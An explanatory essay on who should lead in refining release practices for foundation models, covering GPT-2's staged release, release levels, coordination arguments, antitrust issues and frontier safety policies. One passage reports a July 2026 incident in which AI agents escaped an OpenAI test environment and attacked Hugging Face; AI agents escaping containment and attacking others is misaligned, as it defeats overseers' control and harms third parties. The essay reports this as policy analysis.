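# Who should lead in refining best practices for releasing foundation models

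## What release, best practice and leadership mean

A foundation model is an AI model that an organisation trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is used in chatbots. The organisation that trains a model is called its developer, and it also decides how to release the model. Release can range from publishing a paper to putting the whole model online for download. No law fully settles these decisions. Developers largely rely on recommended practices, and people disagree about whether developers, academic researchers, civil society organisations or philanthropies should improve those practices.

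Much of the debate goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released a language model called GPT-2. The model is tiny by later standards, but its release involved nearly all the parties and gives concrete meanings to terms that people otherwise use loosely.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights) and could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, explained that the laboratory would not publish the trained model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI published a paper, some sampling code and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld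 the dataset, the training code and the full weights. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but hoped to gain time for a discussion.

The rest followed in steps over nine months. OpenAI later corrected the sizes of the smaller models, so two figures circulate for each.

| Step (2019) | Size, as first given and as later listed | What else happened |
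| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 117 million (124 million) | Paper and sampling code |
| May | 345 million (355 million) | OpenAI starts sharing the two larger versions with partners |
| August | 762 million (774 million) | OpenAI names four research partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (1,558 million) | Code, full weights and a detector for GPT-2 text |

The day of the last step comes from ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019), a trade-press report.

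In May OpenAI called the method "staged release", meaning that a developer widens access step by step and uses the time between steps to study what happens. OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with groups working on defences. Before the May step it considered, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others would build the same thing, and whether anyone was already misusing the small model.

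By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, four outside organisations were analysing both the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon built probes for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2 text after the model was trained further on a specialised dataset. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's finding, or misuse of the 774-million model, could change the plan.

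The Cornell results mattered most to the final decision. In an early test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Cornell then asked people to rate the credibility of each model's text out of ten, and the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI explained in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

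That is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. In a staged release, the developer's own earlier releases raise the baseline for judging the next one. The increase was 0.19 points over the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had itself released in August, but 0.84 points over the 355-million-parameter model.

The Middlebury team showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use. OpenAI still published the full model, having seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. The delay may have given defenders time, or GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be useful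 to spammers, and one release isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable.

For a while, other developers followed OpenAI's lead. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size version. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of GROVER, a similar model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts how an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, then kept it private after talking to OpenAI and others. By November,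 though, other organisations had released larger language models, so OpenAI's delay was probably providing very little protection. OpenAI kept to its schedule, explaining that it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

The discussion that OpenAI wanted took place in early March, at a dinner it hosted with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes the event. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as software that finds security holes automatically. One point raised was that refusing to publish might only delay similar work by months or years, so a panel would do better to ask what it could get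 done in that time. Afterwards the hosts surveyed 20 researchers, a sample that Leibowicz and colleagues call unscientific. Some wanted openness in almost all cases, others favoured review before publication, and the rest preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field was going to restrict openness, it should do so by common rules rather than each organisation's private ones.

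OpenAI and the Partnership on AI then began a joint project on publication norms. The resulting white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), still reported no consensus among researchers and concluded that no one group could carry the responsibility alone. OpenAI had judged in August 2019 that coordination between laboratories was "difficult, but possible", and that staged release combined with sharing among partners would probably become a foundation of responsible publication.

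### What counts as a release

GPT-2 shows why "released or not" is a poor question. For most of 2019, the answer depended on which version one meant and who was asking. In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues broke the release decision into four questions in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release*.

A developer decides what to release, to whom, when to widen access, and how to look after the release. It can give access to the existing model by running a test on an outsider's behalf, opening an API (a channel through which outside software sends queries to a model on the developer's servers), or handing over the weights. It can also help others build a similar model by providing assets such as a detailed paper, the training code, the data or computing power. Liang and colleagues describe access widening from trusted colleagues to applicants whom the developer approves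 after a public call, and then to everyone. They want each step to depend on conditions, for example that there has been time for analysis and that the model has met a safety standard. They compare looking after a release to maintaining software, because users need a way to report failures and the developer should warn them when it changes or retires a model.

GPT-2's release was strongest on the questions of *what* and *to whom*. It was less strict about *when* than Liang and colleagues would like, because OpenAI acknowledged that bad findings could change its plan but published no threshold that would have stopped the next step.

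Liang and colleagues use "release" to mean research access only, excluding products. Most later guidance uses a broader meaning. For instance, Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists four types of release, one for research and three for models meant for real use. The broader meaning, making a model or any of its parts available to anyone outside the developer, suits the subject better because weights that a developer posts for researchers are also available to everyone else.

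Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the options by how much outsiders get.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
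| Cloud or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

More open releases make it easier for outsiders to audit and study a model, but harder for the developer to control misuse. The levels do not quite form a single scale, because "staged" describes a sequence of releases, while the others describe how open a model is at a given point. GPT-2's staged release, for example, ended with a downloadable model. A developer can also restrict most of the levels to approved users. Staged releases do not always go as planned. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days in.

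The hosted and API levels are the usual forms of structured access, in which outsiders use a model through a channel that the developer can monitor and close. An open-weight release lets anyone download the trained parameters, and the developer loses this control because it cannot recall copies. People who call a model "open" usually mean that its weights are open, not that it meets Solaiman's fully open level. Partnership on AI (2024) points out that "openness" here refers to the weights, and that the leading open models typically carry licence restrictions on who may use them.

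### Practices, norms, standards, commitments and laws

A best practice is a recommended way of acting that practitioners treat as the benchmark, though it has no legal force of its own. One example is the model card, a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. OpenAI published one with GPT-2, following a format that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. Solaiman found that by early 2023 many releases across AI companies came with some documentation of this kind, although nobody enforced it. Refining a practice is a cycle in which someone proposes it, developers try it, someone checks the results, and the practice changes.

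A norm is what a community expects of its members, whether or not it is written down. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) describes a norm among machine-learning researchers of sharing advances so that others can evaluate them and the field can progress. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-2 went against this norm, and critics suggested that OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI". A proposed best practice can therefore conflict with an existing norm. Crootof, a law professor, calls OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" for trying to change this one.

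Technical standards are more exact. A recognised body adopts a specification, and anyone can then check whether a product meets it. No such standard existed for model release in 2019, and in early 2023 Solaiman still found no overarching standard and no body to write one. A standard might include a figure like OpenAI's estimate that a text detector needs 99.9% accuracy. To turn that figure into a standard, a body would have had to specify the test set and the permitted rate of false alarms, and then get developers to accept both.

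A voluntary commitment is a named organisation's promise about its own conduct. In February 2019, OpenAI promised to discuss its release strategy publicly again in six months, and it did so in August. OpenAI could have dropped the promise without anyone's permission, at risk only to its reputation.

Law binds people who would rather not comply, and model releases can use it through licences. BigScience's BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, for example, both came with a Responsible AI License, which forbids certain uses and lets the model's owner sue over them. Solaiman notes that suing is expensive, and that an owner cannot fully monitor what people do with a model they have downloaded. Legal force therefore differs from practical force, and a private body can sometimes have more practical force. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required researchers who wanted to publish there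 to include a statement on the broader impact of their work.

### Six jobs inside "leading"

Leading the refinement of a practice involves at least six jobs, which need not all be done by the same person or organization. The release of GPT-2 shows who took on each one in that case.

OpenAI *proposed* both staged release and sharing with partners, and others soon joined in. Before the August stage, researchers at the Thoughtful Technology Project and the University of Cambridge had published a working paper on release practices for research into synthetic media.

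Outsiders contributed most in *testing*. Four research institutions and OpenAI's staff examined what GPT-2 could do, but none of the partner studies addressed whether the practice of releasing it in stages made anyone safer. The people who replicated GPT-2 came closest to testing that, by showing how short a head start the delay could give.

*Deciding on the release* was OpenAI's job at every stage; the partners supplied evidence. Crootof asked at the time whether this job should belong to the research team, its institution, an independent board or a government body, and suspected that different kinds of harm would need different structures. Even the review board that Liang and colleagues later proposed for research access would have left the final decision to the developer.

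No one had the job of checking compliance. Anyone could see whether a promised model had appeared, but outsiders mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own reports to know how carefully it had weighed the signs of misuse.

*Paying* is the hardest job to trace. OpenAI built the model and did its own detection and bias work, but it did not say in its posts who funded the university studies. Philanthropy had a peripheral role, through a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York to a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, that paid for part of Crootof's article.

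The Partnership on AI did the *convening*, with OpenAI as co-host. This brought in the people with first-hand knowledge, but it also meant that the company whose decision had prompted the evening helped to run it.

### The parties

Developers train the models and hold the weights, so a model can't be released without them unless it leaks. Academic researchers study models and publish their findings for others to check. Civil society organisations are non-profit advocacy, rights, consumer, labour and community groups that speak for the people whom models affect. None of OpenAI's four research partners was a civil society organisation. Philanthropies fund work on release, and their funding choices influence which questions get attention.

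Governments are a fifth party, since they can make a practice mandatory. OpenAI involved them from the start, urging them in February 2019 to monitor the social effects and spread of AI more systematically. Between the May and August release stages, it testified before the US Congress about synthetic media.

Many organisations don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Non-profit evaluators test models as outsiders, but they often need a developer's cooperation to get access. Mozilla is a foundation that owns a software company and also does policy research. Its *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a research-access programme with an independent body as intermediary. Open research collectives are both developers and researchers. EleutherAI released GPT-J and the dataset behind it, and BigScience trained BLOOM with over 1,000 researchers in more than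 30 working groups. OpenAI is hard to classify too. ADTmag described it as a "non-profit organization" in November 2019, on the day OpenAI published the last of a series of models whose release it alone had controlled.

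## Why developers might need to coordinate on release

Three years after GPT-2, the developers of large language models had gone separate ways. In May 2022, Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience favoured broadly open release. OpenAI offered the public an API, Microsoft gave API access only to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind had published nothing but papers about their largest models. Liang and colleagues, who drew up this comparison, did not expect developers to agree on one policy. They still thought it was a mistake for each developer to set its policy alone, and they gave three reasons:

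1. A single developer that releases an unsafe, powerful model can do significant harm to individuals and society. Liang and colleagues didn't claim that the models of 2022 were that dangerous, only that progress was too fast for anyone to be sure about later ones.
2. Nobody knows how severe the risks are, so developers gain by sharing what they learn. If they work apart, each of them rediscovers the same harms, at a cost to itself and to the public.
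3. Companies have strong economic reasons to move quickly, so they invest too little in responsible development. Collaboration and transparency can help to correct this.

These reasons support different amounts of coordination. To share lessons, developers only need to talk to each other. To prevent a single bad release, someone has to be able to stop or delay a developer that wants to release its model. To correct for competition, developers need reason to believe that their rivals are bearing the same burdens. A reader can therefore accept the case for sharing lessons and reject the case for joint decisions.

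### One wrong judgement among ten

The chance of a harmful release grows with the number of developers who could make one. Suppose ten developers each have an equally capable model, and releasing any of these models would do more harm than good. Each developer tests its model and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases its model is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty developers, it would be about 64%.

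No developer in this example is reckless, since each is right 19 times out of 20. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides what happens, and that member's judgement is likely to be too optimistic.

The 5% is an invented figure, and the assumption of independent errors is doubtful because developers use similar tests, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Suppose that all ten share one judgement half the time, because they rely on the same test, and judge independently the rest of the time. The chance of a harmful release then falls from about 40% to about 23% (half of 5% plus half of 40%). If they always share one judgement, it falls to 5%, the same as for a single developer. But shared errors also make consulting other developers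 less useful, because asking nine more doesn't help if they all rely on the same flawed test.

The calculation also assumes that a release is final. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw it. If developers do this before serious harm occurs in four cases out of five, each one's chance of causing lasting harm drops from 5% to 1%, and the group's chance drops to about 10%. A developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw them, so the curse is most relevant to open-weight releases.

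One response is to require more than one developer to agree before anyone releases a model. But this risks blocking a model that would have done more good than harm. The table assumes that each developer also has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a good model to be harmful, and that all errors are independent.

| Rule for ten developers | Chance that a harmful model comes out | Chance that a good model stays blocked |
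| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one may release | 40% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| Two must judge it safe | 9% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| Six must judge it safe | About 1 in 360,000 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| All ten must judge it safe | Less than 1 in a billion | 40% |

Giving every developer a veto replaces a 40% chance of releasing a harmful model with a 40% chance of blocking a good one. Requiring a second opinion prevents most harmful releases and blocks almost no good models. Even if the developers share one judgement half the time, it cuts the chance of a harmful release from 23% to 7%. But a second opinion takes time, and a developer has to show a rival its model or its test results. A wrongly blocked model can still be released later, though the people it would have helped have to wait.

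Connor Leahy got something like a second opinion on whether to release his replication of GPT-2. He talked to OpenAI and others and then kept it private, though he was free to ignore them.

### Competition and the cost of caution

Liang and colleagues took the point about competition from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI. In that paper, responsible development includes testing a system, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it, all of which takes time. If one company cuts this work to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' get worse, which gives them a reason to cut it too. Once every company has done so, they are in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but their systems are riskier, so they would all have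 been better off if everyone had kept up the work.

Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make safety failures expensive in established industries. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, developers and regulators have trouble measuring its safety, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

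The argument depends on at least a moderate advantage in being first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be one. Companies that enter a market later can benefit from the leader's research and often do better. Askell and colleagues explicitly analyze the more pessimistic scenarios, so they show how competition could erode safety work but not how much it does.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier:

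- The companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating while others cooperate.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

By these conditions, some release practices should be much easier to agree on than others. A developer that spends two extra weeks on testing loses little if its rivals don't do the same, whereas one that withholds a finished product for a year could lose its customers. Companies could also hold to a common level of safety work and still compete on everything else.

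### The proposed review board

Liang and colleagues wanted norms to grow out of individual decisions, and proposed a foundation models review board to help make them. The process would have five steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it most wants.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, with the goals, the type of access needed and a plan for handling ethical and security risks.
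3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal and can put questions to the researcher.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The board would include people from universities, industry and civil society, with knowledge of the technology and its social effects. Liang and colleagues thought that the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without developers might achieve little and be unrealistic. A developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would know it had. Liang and colleagues also expected the discussion to change some developers' minds.

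The board would have suited the second reason for coordination, shared learning, better than the first. It would have dealt only with research access, so a developer that wanted to release its weights publicly wouldn't have needed to consult it. Its opinions would have reached only the developers that chose to take part, who were probably not the ones most likely to release a model rashly.

No such board seems to have taken hold. In 2024 Mozilla was still recommending that an independent body act as an intermediary for research access. Liang and colleagues had warned that the board would work only if everyone had strong incentives to join, and those for developers look weak. Developers would have received advice, help from researchers and relief from sole responsibility for release standards. In return they would have had to discuss access to their models with outsiders and let the public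 see each time they rejected the board's advice. They could run their own access programmes without doing either. The proposal also had no named funder for the board. This explanation is an inference from the board's proposed design, and developers may have had other reasons.

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed their own channel for coordination, a non-profit called the Frontier Model Forum. According to an April 2026 Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun using it to share information about "adversarial distillation", a technique for replicating a model's outputs. Sharing this information also protects the companies' own investments, so it is weak evidence that they would cooperate where caution costs them sales.

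*Coordinated Pausing* makes the more demanding proposal that developers coordinate pauses when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for pausing, but the experts were not asked whether a laboratory should also pause when a rival finds such capabilities.

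### Objections to coordination

Variety in release policies is useful because people can compare the results. If every developer had kept its weights private, nobody would know much about the benefits or harms of publishing them. Liang and colleagues' proposal allows variety, since the board would judge each request separately and developers could reach different decisions. But somebody still has to collect and compare the results, and nobody can stop an experiment with open weights if it goes badly.

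Another objection is that open releases had not done the harm that people feared. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a statement by 18 experts, found no compelling evidence that a major AI company had released an open model that it clearly shouldn't have. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had brought together the experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society organisations in Italy that April. Their agreement is informative because they had previously disagreed and reached it through several days of structured discussion, though the statement is not a systematic count of harms.

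Bateman and colleagues called the finding "tentative at best". They thought that small models, especially ones built to do harm, needed more attention, and that methods for assessing a model's overall impact were immature. A lack of evidence means less when few people have good tools for finding it. The experts also supported staged release or structured access for models with especially dangerous capabilities, which they expected some future models to have. Their finding therefore counts against restricting the ordinary open models of 2024, but much less against having a procedure ready for more dangerous ones.

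The best-known incident since then came in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. The harm came from a model that OpenAI was still testing, so the incident isn't evidence that an open release was a mistake. It does suggest that the models of 2026 can do things that experts had no chance to observe in 2024, and that some precautions need to come before release.

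Coordination could also entrench the largest companies. They can afford long tests and legal staff, so they could agree on a standard that smaller rivals can't meet. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Including people from outside the industry on a board would offer some protection, and so would requirements that scale with a model's capability instead of applying to everyone. Neither would help much if the large companies supplied most of the money and expertise.

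Developers outside an agreement can ignore it. Suppose that seven of the ten developers in the example agree not to release a model unless all seven judge it safe. The chance that someone releases a harmful model falls from 40% to 14%, so a partial agreement can still be worth having. But the three developers who stay out may be less careful than the rest. If each of them has a 20% chance of misjudging a harmful model, the agreement lowers the chance of a harmful release only from 64% to 49%. The three may also win customers while the others wait.

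Developers disagree enough to make a complete agreement unlikely. In July 2026, Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting open-weight models (Willison, 2026). Three days later it published its own position, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people could misuse models for cyber or biological attacks but denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

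On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It concerned the speed of development more than release. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the full text. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society might need more time, they wrote, but each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

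Workers at several AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which had 1,324 signatories by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

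Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the letter using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies feel this pressure to defect, but weaker evidence that the pressure is decisive, because OpenAI had just paused training on its own after the Hugging Face attack. Still, a company that can pause alone for a few weeks after a frightening incident may be unable to pause alone for a year as a precaution.

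On 3 September, five state lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately rather than wait for the government. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for a framework that third parties can verify, and does not treat it as a replacement for legislation. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, supported him the same day.

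### Competition law

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs claim the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through public statements on 12 September, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' letter as an early sign of coordination. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to the companies agreeing to do so.

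The main relevant US law is the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such an agreement. Askell and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2019. A price war is also a collective action problem for companies, but it benefits customers, so competition law bars companies from agreeing to end it. Whether an agreement on release protects the public or just the companies depends on its terms.

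The plaintiffs may have trouble proving that they lost anything. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case over Google's search agreements, in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims because they had no evidence that better search options would have existed without the agreements. AI subscribers might similarly have to show which better models they would have received. The update, dated 8 November, mentions no ruling in their case.

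Companies also have little official guidance. The two federal competition agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies considered the guidelines outdated, partly because they did not address technologies such as AI, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. They opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026), accepted comments until 21 May.

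Meanwhile, AI companies sought an exemption from antitrust law. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to get an exemption through Congress. By early October, companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

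Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate such cooperation and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

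The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One said industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety benefits against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court case in which engineers argued unsuccessfully that public safety justified a ban on competitive bidding. If this expert is right, a sincere and well-founded fear of a dangerous release would not by itself make an agreement lawful.

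The law probably treats some kinds of coordination very differently from others. In 2014 the agencies announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising competition concerns. Mondaq suggests this as a model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but cautions that it may not cover agreements about capabilities, the pace of development or the timing of releases. It advises companies to keep any collaboration narrow, limit the exchange of sensitive business information and continue to make their own decisions. The 2022 review board would have met the last condition, because each developer kept the final say on access to its models. A rule that no developer may release until a second one agrees would be much harder to defend.

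## Expertise and control as grounds for developers to lead

Competition lawyers advise AI companies to keep making their own release decisions, and there are also reasons outside competition law for them to do so. Developers know their systems better than anyone else, only they can change a model before its release, and they can revise a practice in weeks, where a legislature may need years. In 2021, Alex Tamkin of Stanford and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic went further and treated leadership as a duty, writing that organisations at the cutting edge have a "unique ability and responsibility" to set norms for others, as recounted in Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022).

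This argument is easier to judge as three separate questions: whether developers understand the model, whether they understand its effects on people, and whether they are entitled to decide on its release.

### What developers know and what they control

A developer can inspect a model's training data and weights, test versions without safeguards, and compare the model with its predecessors. Most outsiders see only the finished product. But full access doesn't guarantee that a developer can tell whether a model is dangerous, which matters most for a release. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger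 models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic had similar trouble judging whether its models could automate AI research. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than the company liked. Outsiders with the same access might do no better. Still, once test results are no longer clear, the decision depends largely on how much risk is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority on that.

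Most knowledge of a model's effects comes from its use. After about two years of running its API, OpenAI concluded that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone, and that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. This supports developers' claim to lead, since the company that hosts a model sees how people use it, but it also means that OpenAI's expectations before release were a poor guide to actual misuse. A developer that publishes weights never gets most of this information about use. Even a host sees only the requests and the answers, while a teacher or a fraud investigator may see what people do with the answers afterwards.

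Developers largely do control their models. Unless the weights leak, only the developer can retrain a model, add a filter to it or withhold it. Developers are therefore needed to carry out a practice, but that doesn't mean they should write it. Similarly, only a factory's staff can close its valves, but they don't normally set the limit on what may flow into the river. Anthropic seems to agree. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are adequate.

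Developers can revise practices quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of this policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from late February 2026 onwards. Some changes fixed problems, such as two unclear passages that readers had pointed out, but others made the policy easier to meet. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards, it stopped requiring those safeguards to withstand sophisticated insiders.

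Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. It had found that the short interval led to rushed tests. According to the changelog in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, few employees could steal a model, and people seeking weapons were more likely to get unguarded access by tricking the model than by stealing it. These may well be good reasons, but Anthropic itself decided whether to change a rule it had found hard to meet, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it had learned something or just wanted an easier rule.

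### The joint recommendations of 2022

In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all offered language models through APIs, jointly published three recommendations for developers in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022).

- *Prohibit misuse.* Publish rules against uses such as spam, fraud and fake grassroots campaigns, and enforce them with rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before they go live.
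- *Mitigate unintentional harm.* Evaluate models thoroughly, reduce bias in the training data, and document the weaknesses that remain, such as a tendency to write insecure code.
- *Collaborate with stakeholders.* Build diverse teams, seek broad input, publish lessons about safety and misuse, and insist on good conditions for the workers who review a model's outputs.

The three companies hoped that this advice would be useful whatever a developer's release strategy. Anyone can evaluate and document a model, but the advice on enforcement fits only the kind of release the companies knew. Rate limits, monitoring and application approval all depend on a channel that the developer controls, so they don't work for downloaded weights.

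The recommendations also contained no thresholds or deadlines and did not assign anyone to check compliance. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied statements of support, but none promised to follow the recommendations. A director at CSET also welcomed them, as did Percy Liang of Stanford, who had published a proposal for a review board the month before. But Liang wanted academia, industry and civil society to help write more detailed norms, and he stressed that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. OpenAI published his comment beneath the recommendations. Outsiders could therefore endorse and criticize them publicly, but the only named authors are the three companies that issued the recommendations.

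### Frontier safety policies and the Seoul commitments

In a frontier safety policy, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These policies are much more exact than the 2022 recommendations. The idea came from outside the companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, calling it the Responsible Scaling Policy.

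The central device is an if-then commitment. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic had to introduce safeguards called ASL-3, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs and stronger protection against theft of its weights. If Anthropic couldn't introduce adequate safeguards in time, it was supposed to pause.

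OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) identified three signatories that had detailed policies before the summit. The December 2025 edition identified twelve with detailed policies.

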